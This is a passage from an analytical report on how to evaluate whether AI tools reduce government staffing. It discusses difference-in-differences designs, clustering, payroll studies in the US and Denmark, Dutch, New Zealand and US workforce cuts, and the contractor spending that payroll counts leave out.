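The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. The effect reaches full size between November 2023 and October 2024, but the government's largest Copilot pilot began only at the end of September 2024. Departments may have held back posts because they expected AI to do the work, or staff may already have been saving time by using ChatGPT on their own. Ledingham and colleagues suggest delayed adoption. They also looked at each month from January 2023 to June 2024 separately and found no sudden break. Gradual adoption would produce that pattern, but so would a gradual squeeze on budgets.

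The month effects cannot account for cutbacks in only some departments. Ledingham and colleagues tested whether a cut to administrative grades, which have above-average exposure, explained the result, and the second-year coefficient changed only slightly, to −2.00. But they did not restrict comparisons to groups within the same department, which would have removed the effect of any freeze a single department had imposed.

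Ledingham and colleagues used annual headcount statistics for the 709 groups with at least three years of data. They found about 4% fewer staff for each standard deviation of exposure, with a margin of error from roughly 10% fewer to 2% more. Because each group has at most six annual figures, they conclude that this check can neither confirm nor contradict the fall in adverts. They also state that their analysis does not establish that AI caused it.

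### When did the AI arrive?

The Civil Service study uses the release of ChatGPT as the start date for AI because it has no record of when each department or team began using the technology. A survey would not fill this gap, because staff and their employers would give very different dates. In their March 2025 survey, Esnaashari and colleagues asked public-sector workers whether they used generative AI and whether their organisation had adopted AI of any kind.

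| Region | Respondents who had used generative AI at work | Respondents who said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 65% | 19% |
| UK | 55% | 36% |
| US | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |

The gap is even wider in EU education, where 86% of respondents used some form of AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it. The EU sample has only 568 people across seven countries, and some respondents probably did not know what their employer had bought. Even so, an evaluator who used the employer's adoption date would often date the start of staff use several months or years too late.

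A comparison group may include many workers who already use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 41% of surveyed Danish workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged use. If chatbots reduced each user's hours by 10%, comparing the two kinds of workplace would show average hours only 3.5% lower where use was encouraged, because the share of workers using chatbots differs by 35 percentage points. This correctly estimates the effect of encouragement, but it understates the effect of using a chatbot by a factor of almost three.

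Public registers of government AI do not provide better dates for AI adoption. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI "use cases". *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report by the US think tank Brookings, counted more than 3,600 entries from 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth reflects clearer reporting rules, and the five agencies with the most entries accounted for over half of the total.

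Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of the entries were pilots or had not yet gone into use. An evaluator who dated AI adoption from an entry's first appearance would therefore often look for savings from software that was not yet in regular use. Agencies write the entries themselves, and some offices are unsure what to report. The combined lists for 2023 and 2024 also lack identifiers for tracking a system from year to year. Brookings could match a little over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, roughly half of the 2024 total. If an agency renames a tool, it looks like one tool was dropped and another added.

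An evaluator can still use an inventory to decide which offices to ask. The timing of adoption should come from the software's logs, measured as the share of cases each month in which staff used the tool. This share is a better measure of adoption than a single launch date because most teams start slowly. If an office uses the tool on 10% of its cases in March and 70% in September, any saving should grow between those months. A saving that appears in full in March probably has another cause.

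### Working through a staggered rollout

An agency that logs when each office gets an AI tool can use a staggered rollout to measure the tool's effect on hours per case directly. Suppose 40 offices do the same work, and the agency gives the tool to 20 of them in January and to the other 20 a year later. Before January, both groups need 500 staff hours for every 1,000 cases.

| | Before January | During the year | Change |
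|---|---|---|---|
| Early offices (with AI) | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| Later offices (not yet) | 500 | 485 | −15 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −35 |

The early offices improved by 50 hours, but the later offices improved by 15 without the tool, perhaps because of a shorter form. The early offices would presumably have made that 15-hour improvement anyway, so the tool accounts for 35 hours, or 7% of the original 500. An evaluator who looked only at the early offices would have attributed all 50 hours to the tool.

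If the agency handles a million cases a year, saving 35 hours per 1,000 cases frees 35,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, so that is about 21 FTE. Without the later offices as a comparison, the estimate would have been 29. Whether the agency can cut 21 posts still depends on pooling the saved time, and it also has to compare contractor hours and error rates in the two groups.

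The 35-hour estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed equally without the tool. The agency can check this by comparing their monthly figures for a year or two before January. If the early offices were already improving by two hours a month while the others were not changing, much of the apparent effect is an existing trend like the one in the Civil Service adverts. Choosing the early offices by lottery makes such a difference between the groups less likely.

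Once the later offices get the tool, a standard regression with office and month effects can misestimate the savings because it partly uses the early offices as a comparison group for the later ones. Suppose the later offices' hours fall from 485 to 450 in the second year, while staff in the early offices get better at using the tool and cut theirs from 450 to 430. Comparing the two groups gives a saving of 35 − 20, or 15 hours, although the tool saved the later offices 35. Evaluators avoid this by comparing offices only with others that don't have the tool yet, which is no longer possible when the last offices get it.

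### Why 2,000 people can count as 340

If each of the 40 offices has 50 caseworkers, the agency has records for 2,000 people, but it does not have 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. Caseworkers in one office share a manager, a local population and a computer system, so when one speeds up the others often do too. The effective sample is:

effective sample = people ÷ (1 + (people per office − 1) × ρ)

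Here ρ is the share of the variation between caseworkers that comes from differences between offices. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 2,000 caseworkers provide about as much information as 340 unrelated people. Adding caseworkers in the same 40 offices could never raise this effective sample above 400, so increasing it much further would require more offices.

Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, the change in hours per 1,000 cases varies between offices with a standard deviation of 40. With 20 offices in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the estimated saving of 35 hours runs from about 10 to 60 hours, or 6 to 35 posts. An analyst who treated the caseworkers as independent would get the same estimate but report an interval of about 25 to 45 hours, or 15 to 27 posts, which is too narrow because it ignores the variation between offices.

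Repeated observations cause the same problem. Forty offices observed for 24 months give 960 observations, but these are not independent, because an office that is slow in May is usually slow in June. Ledingham and colleagues allowed for this by clustering, which meant calculating the uncertainty from 949 groups rather than 74,022 group-months. But the groups belong to 83 departments, and a department that runs short of money may stop advertising jobs in all its groups at once, so clustering by department would probably have given larger p-values.

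### Payroll studies of the wider labour market

Economists have also looked for AI's effects in payroll records covering whole economies, and the two leading studies seem to disagree. The US study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), compares occupations by their exposure to AI. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company that pays one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, a 19% fall relative to the less exposed group. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers seems to come mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving.

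Like the Civil Service adverts, these figures compare exposed jobs with other jobs and do not record who uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring show a gap in the same direction but vary more with the choices made in the analysis.

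The most important caveat for government, given in a footnote, is that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Revisions to the survey weights explain part of the difference. Many public employees work in those sectors, so the 19% is a poor guide to public employers until someone explains the rest.

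Unlike the US study, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' answers about their actual use of AI to official Danish records of hours and pay. Their 2024 survey covers 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including teachers and office clerks. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users in workplaces without encouragement. The monthly records show that the whole gap existed before November 2022, so a study with data from a single year might have mistaken it for an effect of AI. After adjusting for the gap and for users' slightly faster earlier growth, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out any larger than 2%. The Civil Service regression does not remove the earlier trend.

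Workplaces showed the same result, as employers that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours relative to others, again within 2%. Young people's employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it has in the US, but workplaces that encouraged AI did not cause the fall. Even at the edge of the margin of error, they could account for only about 0.14 points of the 0.6-percentage-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

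The Danish evidence is the strongest reason for caution about the British adverts. A comparison based only on exposure to AI would have found a decline in junior jobs in Denmark, which would naturally have been read as AI replacing them. Data on adoption leaves little support for that explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard mention the wider economy and hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as other possible causes. However, their comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect if employers of all kinds hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve.

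The Danish results for teachers are the closest to direct evidence for public employers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on teachers' pay or on employment at their workplaces, although the margins of error for single occupations are wide. Central agreements set teachers' pay, so flat pay is weak evidence on whether AI saves them time. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new tasks because of AI, mostly checking and responding to their pupils' use of it.

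*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) argues that finding no effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 0.36 of an hour for each hour of use. If employers had turned every saved hour into lower employment, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. When Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known comparison from US household survey data, they could rule out only declines larger than 0.39%, so they could not exclude the 0.36% decline.

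The data show no clear job losses, but they would fit equally well whether employers converted all of the saved time into fewer jobs or none of it. Meng and Chen chose their method after seeing the results, and their calculation assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure. A different method or assumption would not remove the basic problem, because a saving of about 2% is small compared with the usual ups and downs in employment.

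An agency looking for a 2% saving faces the same problem. In the 40-office example, that is 10 hours per 1,000 cases. The rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect gives 16 × (40 ÷ 10)², or 256 offices in each group. Detecting the 35-hour saving would take 21 in each group.

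## Separating AI from staff cuts ordered for other reasons

An AI saving of 2% is hard for studies to detect even when little else is changing, and several governments have ordered staff cuts many times larger. In October 2026 the Dutch government estimated that its savings plan would remove about 25,000 (15.6%) of the 160,016 FTE in central government by 2035. New Zealand's government announced in May 2026 that it would cut 8,700 posts, about 14% of the public service's 63,912 FTE that June. In the United States, a series of presidential directives began in January 2025, and by June the major agencies had about 134,000 fewer staff. UK departments are shrinking to fit the administration budgets that the Treasury set in 2025, and the business department calls its restructure "AI-enabled".

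Orders like these reduce staffing whether or not any software works. Four questions help to show whether AI took over the work of the people who left:

1. Did the government set the target before it had evidence of what AI could save?
2. Did units that used more AI shrink more than the others?
3. Did the volume and quality of the service hold up?
4. Did the agency later replace or rehire the people who left?

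No single answer settles the matter. A minister can guess right without evidence, and an agency may hire again because it has new duties.

### Target first, evidence later

The Dutch cabinet took its savings targets from the budget table of its coalition agreement: €0.4 billion a year for efficiency and €1 billion for "renewal" of the civil service, both by 2030. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge of the programme, repeated them in an interior ministry letter to parliament on 26 June 2026 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Modernisering van de overheid*, 2026). In the same letter, written after the targets were set, he listed AI for repetitive administrative work as something the government would investigate.

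Four months later, on 26 October, Van der Burg gave a figure for the staff cuts for the first time, as Darroch (2026) reports in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI so government can cut payroll*. His new letter to parliament sets a savings target of €901 million in 2027, rising to €3.49 billion in 2035, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026). The cabinet will not present its goals and savings proposals for AI until the first quarter of 2027.

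The government has not said how many of the 25,000 posts AI should replace, though the headline of Collins (2026), *Netherlands to replace 25,000 government jobs with AI in efficiency drive*, attributes all of them to AI. The estimate of 25,000 seems to be derived from the planned savings, since the government says the final number depends partly on the pay bands of the posts cut. The €3.49 billion in savings comes to about €140,000 a post, well above a typical salary, so it presumably includes savings on things other than pay. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) describes such savings in the plan, including one desk for every two employees, the sale of surplus buildings and joint purchasing.

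The government's own review limits how much AI could contribute. About a third of the savings is expected to come from a general efficiency gain, capped at 0.5% a year, and the rest from changing or ending public functions. If posts fell in proportion to the savings, efficiency gains of all kinds would account for about 8,300 of the 25,000. AI would account for an unknown part of those, unless next year's AI plan goes beyond the cap.

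Parliament has called for much larger gains. Van der Burg gave as one reason for the cuts a series of non-binding motions that ask for 20% higher government productivity through AI, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Staff who became 20% more productive would need 16.7% fewer hours for the same work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2). For 160,016 FTE, that is about 26,700 posts. This is close to the planned 25,000 cuts, but that may be a coincidence. Members of parliament asked for the 20%, and nobody measured it. By comparison, 0.5% a year adds up to only about 4.5% over the nine years to 2035.

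The UK's targets did not come from evidence about AI either. The Treasury kept the £45 billion digitisation estimate out of the 2025 Spending Review, its October 2026 efficiency plan gives no monetary figure for AI, and the business department's Copilot evaluation did not establish any productivity gain. The US case is the clearest, because the January 2025 hiring freeze applied regardless of what software an office used. It covered almost the whole civilian government and exempted functions such as immigration enforcement and national security.

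An evaluator cannot use the size of a staff cut ordered for other reasons as evidence of the size of AI's effect, because nobody based the cut on an estimate of that effect. AI may still turn out to do the work of everyone who leaves.

### AI use and the depth of the cut

Dutch staff cuts vary widely between organisations, but this variation could mislead an evaluator trying to measure the effect of AI. EconoTimes reports that many organisations could lose about 20% of their staff, some close to 45% and one as much as 60%. The deepest cuts are partly due to temporary budgets running out. Suppose an office of 200 people pays 90 of them from temporary money to clear up an old benefits scandal, and gives everyone an AI assistant. When the money ends, the office shrinks by 45%. A comparison of AI use with lost posts would make the assistant appear responsible for the reduction.

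Comparing job losses in offices with and without AI can also hide a real effect. If a ministry orders every office to shrink by 20% and they all comply, offices with AI lose the same share of posts as those without, even if the AI does a fifth of the work. Its effect then shows up in queues, errors and overtime. And if the ministry gives the software first to the offices with the deepest cuts, to help them cope, offices with AI will lose more posts even if the software is useless.

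An evaluator should compare offices that received the same order to cut staff, excluding posts whose funding was due to end anyway. Hours per case and queue length are better outcomes to measure than the number of posts, because the order has already fixed that number.

The US federal government in 2025 is the extreme example. Agencies listed 69% more uses of AI in their inventories than in 2024, according to Brookings, and figures in The Straits Times imply that about 300,000 employees left during the year. The directives explain the timing well enough without AI, even though staffing fell as AI spread. Besides the freeze, the government offered employees pay until the end of September if they agreed to resign, and people close to retirement had good reason to accept the offer regardless of what software their office used.

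The American figures also measure different things. The 300,000 figure is the number of people who left, while the 134,000 figure is the fall in staff at the major agencies over the first part of the year. Agencies also hired during 2025, so the number of leavers overstates the net fall. An employee who stopped work in March but drew pay until September could count as gone in spring or in autumn, depending on the records. A study that matched AI use to the wrong date could get the timing of an effect wrong by six months.

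Reorganisation causes a similar problem in the UK. Staff figures that span the Department for Business and Trade and its successor may mix posts that disappeared with posts that moved between departments, so an evaluator would have to follow individual teams.

### Fewer people doing less

Van der Burg has acknowledged that efficiency will not cover all the Dutch reductions. He told parliament that the government would have to choose what to do "less or not at all", Darroch reports. The cabinet has promised to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year. It also wants to reduce its 28 permanent advisory councils and roughly 150 advisory committees, and to run far fewer policy evaluations than the current 400 or so a year.

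All of these remove work, and an evaluator has to subtract that work before attributing any reduction to AI. Suppose, using invented hours, that each of the 400 policy evaluations a year takes 500 staff hours, or 200,000 hours in total. The government then halves the number of evaluations to 200, and an AI tool halves the time each one takes. The work now needs 50,000 hours, 150,000 fewer than before.

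The government had decided to run fewer evaluations anyway, so without AI it would have spent 100,000 hours on 200 evaluations at 500 hours each. AI therefore saved 50,000 hours, a third of the total fall of 150,000, and the decision to run fewer evaluations saved the other 100,000. Crediting AI with half of the original 200,000 hours would count savings on evaluations the government had already decided not to run. If the government had chosen to run fewer evaluations only because it expected AI to fill the gap, the split would be open to argument. This is one reason to record the decision, and the grounds for it, when ministers make it.

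The evaluator also needs an earlier baseline for quality, because quality can improve for reasons other than AI. *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (May 2026), a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, reports that freedom-of-information requests to Dutch ministries rose by 7% in 2025 and that the share answered on time rose by more than 10 percentage points. Van der Burg credited investment in record-keeping and better procedures. If the same improvement had come in 2028, after a wide rollout of AI, most people would probably have credited AI.

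He now wants to tighten the rules on such requests because many are too broad. Tighter rules would probably shorten the queue and free staff, but some people would no longer get the documents they asked for. This would look like an improvement if an evaluator measured only response times, so the evaluator would also need to know how many requests ministries refused and how many people appealed.

Chatbots raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the cabinet wants them to take over administrative steps and answer the public around the clock. A contact centre that counts conversations will record a sharp rise in output. The useful measure is the number of people whose problem the chatbot solved without a second call or a visit to another office.

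### What happened after earlier cuts

Every Dutch cabinet since Ruud Lubbers became prime minister in 1982 has wanted to cut the civil service, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). From 2000 to 2018, staffing stayed between about 115,000 and 125,000 FTE. It then grew by about 46,500 FTE, or 41%, by the end of 2025. Even if all the planned cuts succeed, central government will have about 135,000 FTE, 19% more than in 2018.

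Because of this history, a study's starting year matters. An evaluator who compares 2035 with 2025 will find a large fall in staffing and may attribute it to the technology of that decade, but comparing 2035 with 2018 will show growth. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public services, told EenVandaag that the government should look at each department and ask who joined in the past six years, why, and what they achieved. He was giving policy advice, but such a review would also give evaluators the best available account of which posts might have been cut even without AI.

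Estimating AI's effect by extending a past trend is no safer. Dutch FTE grew by 6% in 2024 and by 2% in 2025, and the ministry attributes the slowdown to an earlier savings target, which began to reduce departments' budgets in 2025. An analyst who assumed that 6% growth would continue would have expected about 6,300 more FTE at the end of 2025 than there were. An agency that had launched an AI tool that January could have attributed the whole difference to the tool.

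Payroll numbers can also change when people switch employer but keep doing the same work. The share of contractors in Dutch central government fell from 15.4% to 13.1% during 2025, and Van der Burg acknowledged in an interior ministry (BZK) answer to parliament that bringing contractors onto the payroll can raise the FTE count. Some of that year's 2% growth may therefore reflect contractors becoming employees rather than additional labour.

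New Zealand's baseline is also moving. Its public service grew by 2% in the year to June 2026, so staffing was still rising when the government announced the cut. If that growth continued for three years, the service would reach about 67,800 FTE. Compared with that projection, a fall to 55,200 would look like a cut of 12,600 posts instead of 8,700, but the extra 3,900 would be posts that were forecast and never existed. The general election of 7 November 2026 also came within months of the announcement, so a study has to record which target was in force when each post was removed.

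The UK Civil Service shrank in the early 2010s, then grew by more than a third in a decade, to over 500,000 staff, so a fall in staffing that lasts three or four years can be temporary. Because Brexit and the pandemic brought new work, the growth does not show that the earlier cuts removed people whose work still needed doing.

An evaluator should therefore track the work as well as the posts. Suppose an agency removes 200 posts. Over the next three years it refills 60 of them, a neighbouring agency hires 50 people to deal with the resulting appeals, and a supplier adds 40 people to run the new system. The net reduction in labour is 50 posts, a quarter of the announced number. If the agency refills the 60 posts because parliament has given it a new benefit to administer, the evaluator should not subtract them from the cut.

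### The argument over setting targets first

Supporters of firm targets have a good reason not to wait for the pilots. A pilot adds a tool to an office but leaves its forms, approval steps and computer systems unchanged, while the Dutch plan would change those too. It would give citizens and businesses a single digital counter for the whole of government, and the cabinet is considering a legal framework that would let agencies exchange data more easily, so that people need not supply the same information twice. No trial of a writing assistant can measure what that would save, because the savings come from eliminating work. A department that can keep all its staff also has little reason to take on the disruption of such changes.

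If this is right, small pilots understate AI's potential, perhaps by a lot. The Tony Blair Institute, which estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector working time, argued that the speed of the gains is "within the government's gift to determine". The Straits Times reports that Blair called in summer 2026 for a new kind of workforce instead of retraining. Supporters can add that today's models have long been better than the tools used in most published government trials.

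Van der Burg makes a more modest case in an interview with van Trigt (2026), *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*. He said the government has to manage with fewer people partly because it is the biggest competitor for other employers who need staff, and that it must invest before it can save. Competition for staff would be a reason to shrink the civil service even if AI saved nothing. The need to invest first suggests that if a department cuts posts before spending anything on new systems, those systems probably did not replace the staff.

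Van der Meer criticised the government for starting with an amount of money or a number of posts, which he called extremely strange. He pointed to shortages in prisons, in support for the courts and at the agency that runs roads and waterways. He also expects AI to struggle with work that depends on direct contact with citizens and businesses, and fears that Van der Burg overestimates it. Marieke Blom of ING noted that hiring rose after previous Dutch cuts, and said AI can create work for the state when people use it to send complaints. Unions and the Institute for Government also argue that earlier cuts did not last, and that no country has yet shown AI replacing public servants on this scale.

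The Dutch government's own review supports the critics. It found that earlier digitisation and automation projects did not reduce staff and costs as expected, because new responsibilities, extra capacity needs and contractors absorbed part of the gains. According to Monterie, Van der Burg warned parliament that AI is no miracle cure, but the plan still relies on it to reduce the number of officials. The OECD found in 2025 that governments' use of AI trailed the private sector's and that their projects often stayed in pilot phases.

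The historical record clearly favors the critics. Supporters can fairly answer that the record covers weaker technology, since software that moved forms online could not read a file and draft the decision. But their case also depends on AI saving more work in an office under pressure to shrink than in one without that pressure, and this has not been tested in the past or in the pilots.

### An experiment that could decide it

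That claim can be tested because it predicts a particular pattern across four kinds of office. The table shows invented results for offices that each began with 100 caseworkers deciding 6,000 claims a month.

| | No cut ordered | 20% cut ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 staff, 6,000 claims (60 each) | 80 staff, 5,120 claims (64 each) |
| With AI | 100 staff, 6,600 claims (66 each) | 80 staff, 6,000 claims (75 each) |

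Pressure alone raises output by 4 claims per person, perhaps because people drop meetings and side projects. AI alone raises it by 6. If the two simply added up, the office with both would decide 70 claims per person, or 5,600 in total, and its queue would grow by 400 a month. In the table it decides 75 per person and keeps up. The extra is:

(75 − 64) − (66 − 60) = 5 claims per person

Supporters of firm targets are promising those 5 claims. A result close to zero would mean that the pilots' estimate of the AI's effect was about right, and that the rest of the cut was covered by reduced service or by staff working in the evenings.

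Comparing only offices that were ordered to shrink could not show whether the order made the AI more useful. That requires some offices without a cut, and a government in a hurry to save money will be reluctant to exempt any. Offices scheduled for later cuts could serve as the comparison group for a year or two, as in a staggered rollout.

The experiment needs many offices. Because the extra combines four averages instead of two, the usual rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting an effect doubles:

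offices needed in each of the four groups ≈ 32 × (standard deviation ÷ effect to detect)²

If output per person varies between offices with a standard deviation of 8 claims, detecting an extra 5 claims takes about 82 offices in each of four groups, or about 330 in all. Adjusting for each office's output before the cut could roughly halve the number needed. A single ministry's headquarters would have too few offices, but a national network of benefit or tax offices might have enough.

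The results would be credible only if they included error rates, successful appeals and contractor hours from the start, and if someone checked for rehiring three or four years later. They would prove supporters right if offices with AI kept up with demand with 80 people, at the same quality, while matched offices without it fell behind. They would prove critics right if both groups fell equally far behind, or if the offices with AI kept up at first but later began to recruit. The Dutch target rises in steps from 2027 to 2035, and the AI plans are due before most of the cuts, so the government still has time to choose by lottery which offices get the new tools first.

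## Counting contractors, consultants and AI suppliers

Payroll records leave out contracted work, so they can understate or overstate the savings from AI. If an agency uses AI for work it used to buy, such as translation or routine programming, and lets the contract lapse, its staff count stays the same and shows no saving. An agency may also cut staff and then pay suppliers to connect the AI to its case system, run a helpdesk, clean the data and check the output. The staff count then overstates the saving if the suppliers' workers take over some of the work of those who left.

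### The ledger for one agency

An invented agency employs 1,000 people at £50,000 each, including pensions and employer's tax, and spends £10 million a year on contractors. Two years after buying an AI system, it delivers the same services at the same quality with 940 staff. Its contractors now cost £12.2 million because a supplier integrates and supports the system. The AI itself costs £1.1 million. A full-time contractor costs £110,000 a year.

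| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 940 | −60 |
| Contractor-years | 91 | 111 | +20 |
| Total person-years | 1,091 | 1,051 | −40 |
| Staff cost | £50.0m | £47.0m | −£3.0m |
| Contractor cost | £10.0m | £12.2m | +£2.2m |
| AI cost | 0 | £1.1m | +£1.1m |
| Total cost | £60.0m | £60.3m | +£0.3m |

The agency cut its own staff by 6%, but the total labour it uses, including its suppliers' workers, fell by only 3.7%, and its spending rose by 0.5%. If AI was the only change, it replaced the work of 40 people, and taxpayers paid slightly more for the same service. The agency could still make a cashable saving later if some of the supplier's work was a one-off and the posts stay empty.

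The result depends heavily on the £110,000 cost of a contractor-year. The agency can estimate this figure from contracts that bill by the hour. If those contracts cost £4 million and cover 61,800 hours, an hour costs about £64.70, and a working year of 1,700 hours costs about £110,000. Applying the same rate to contracts that report no hours is a guess. At £80,000 per contractor-year, the extra £2.2 million would buy about 27 people's time, and the net reduction would be 33. At £150,000, the net reduction would be 45.

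Invoices also cover things other than labour. If £500,000 of the extra £2.2 million paid for cloud servers, only £1.7 million paid for people's time, and the net reduction would again be close to 45. An evaluator therefore needs the invoices split into labour, software and equipment before converting any of the spending into a number of people.

Now suppose the agency keeps all 1,000 staff, but its programmers use AI to write code the agency used to buy, and contractor spending falls from £10 million to £7.8 million. The agency has cut 20 person-years of labour, but a study of its payroll would find no effect.

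### What American and British records contain

US law requires federal agencies to compile and review inventories of their service contracts. According to the government's *Service Contract Inventory* page, the reviews help managers judge whether they are using contractors appropriately or should rebalance the workforce. The public file for fiscal 2025 draws on the Federal Procurement Data System, which records contract awards, and the System for Award Management, where suppliers register. Civilian agencies reported $161 billion in contract obligations in fiscal 2011, including $126 billion for services, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

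Dollar amounts in such records are hard to convert into hours worked. An obligation is a commitment to pay, so a contract can appear in the year it is signed even if the work takes three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* explains that an agency awarding an indefinite-delivery contract may not know when it will place orders or how large they will be. The evaluator therefore has to add up the individual orders and ignore the headline value. An invoice on a fixed-price contract shows the work delivered and the price, so any figure for hours has to come from a separate report by the supplier.

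Agencies have not always relied on their own inventories. POGO's *GAO Report Finds Federal Agencies Must Improve Service Contract Inventories* cites the GAO's finding that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole US government, did not use its inventories for department-level decisions. That finding is more than a decade old, but an evaluator should still check a sample of entries against the contracts.

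Brookings used the separate inventories of federal AI to measure how often suppliers were involved. Among the roughly 1,600 entries for 2025 that name the developer, contractors had worked on about 63%, and on 72% of those in full use. The higher share for AI in full use may mean that agencies can test ideas with their own staff but need suppliers to put them into service, or that newer projects rely more on in-house skills. More than half of all entries leave out the developer, and a tool for one office counts as much as a system for thousands of people. Even so, evaluators who find AI in use at a federal agency should also look for supplier invoices.

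For years, British departments have published monthly workforce tables that list agency workers, interim managers, specialist contractors and consultants separately from payroll staff. The tables give numbers of people as well as costs, which makes them more useful here than a spending total. But they cover only people whom a department brings in, and leave out the staff of firms that run a whole service for it, such as the private firms that assess claimants' health for UK disability benefits. If a department sent these firms more cases and cut its own staff, its tables would show a smaller payroll and no increase in consultants. To count the firms' workers, an evaluator would have to ask the suppliers for staffing figures, because a published contract notice usually gives only a value and dates.

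### New Zealand's rise of 7.2%

The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Workforce size* reports that departments spent NZ$655.0 million on contractors and consultants in 2025/26, 7.2% more than the year before. Staff numbers grew by 2.0% over the same period, so departments used more of both kinds of labour, or at least paid more for them.

The 7.2% combines two opposite changes and covers only part of the public sector. Operating spending pays for day-to-day work, while capital spending pays people to build assets such as a computer system. Crown entities are public bodies outside the departments.

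| Contractors and consultants | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments, operating | NZ$353.0m | NZ$441.8m | +25.2% |
| Departments, capital | NZ$258.1m | NZ$213.2m | −17.4% |
| Departments, total | NZ$611.1m | NZ$655.0m | +7.2% |
| Crown entities, police and defence, total | about NZ$1,799m | NZ$1,189m | −33.9% |

Adding the last two rows gives a fall of about 23%. Someone could therefore report a 25% rise, a 7% rise or a 23% fall for the same country and year. The split between operating and capital spending matters particularly for AI. A department that replaces contractors who build software with an AI subscription will report lower capital spending on contractors, and the subscription will probably not count as contractor spending.

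Both the recent rise and the earlier fall can be explained without AI. The Commission attributes the latest increase in operating spending across all the bodies it monitors to investment in front-line services such as education and child protection. Before that, operating spending on contractors fell by 42% in two years, from NZ$2,161 million in 2022/23 to NZ$1,246 million in 2024/25. The government had ordered a cut of NZ$400 million, and RNZ (2025) reported that the public service minister was celebrating a reduction more than twice that size.

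The series also does not count people. In its reply to an *Information request regarding contractors and consultants* (2026), the Commission said it does not collect FTE figures for contractors or consultants, or separate the two groups in its data. The extra NZ$43.9 million that departments spent in 2025/26 would have bought about 220 contractor-years at NZ$200,000 each, or about 146 at NZ$300,000. If suppliers had raised all their rates by 7.2%, the extra money would have bought no additional time.

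Individual agencies can separate contractors from consultants more clearly. Inland Revenue, the New Zealand tax department, defines a contractor as someone who adds capacity in an existing role or on a time-limited piece of work, and a consultant as someone who brings outside expertise to a clearly defined project. Its *Contractors and consultants* shows that operating spending on contractors barely changed, from NZ$17.7 million in 2023–24 to NZ$17.5 million in 2024–25, while spending on consultants fell from NZ$9.4 million to NZ$4.9 million. The 17% fall in the combined total is a poor guide to the change in labour, because hours can be estimated fairly well from contractors' pay but not from a fee for a report.

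### Three cents of AI for a dollar of freelance work

The most direct evidence that buyers replace outside workers with AI comes from private firms. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from his employer, Ramp, a US company that manages business spending. He identified firms that were paying online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, and tracked their payments to those marketplaces, OpenAI and Anthropic until the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

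Stevens reasoned that firms that spent more of their money on freelancers had more to gain from AI. He sorted them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, and used a difference-in-differences regression to compare the more exposed groups with the least exposed. He ran it twice, for spending on the marketplaces and for spending on AI, and divided one result by the other:

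AI spending per dollar lost to freelancers = rise in AI's share of spending ÷ fall in the marketplaces' share

The most exposed group spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each dollar less it spent on freelancers. The next group spent an extra $0.30, but that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure lies somewhere in this tenfold range.

The three-cent estimate does not match the other reported figures. By the last quarter, the most exposed firms had raised AI's share of their spending by 0.8 percentage points and cut the marketplaces' share by 15 points. Dividing these rounded numbers gives about five cents. Stevens also describes the cost saving as 20 to 25 times, which implies four or five cents; three cents would imply 33 times.

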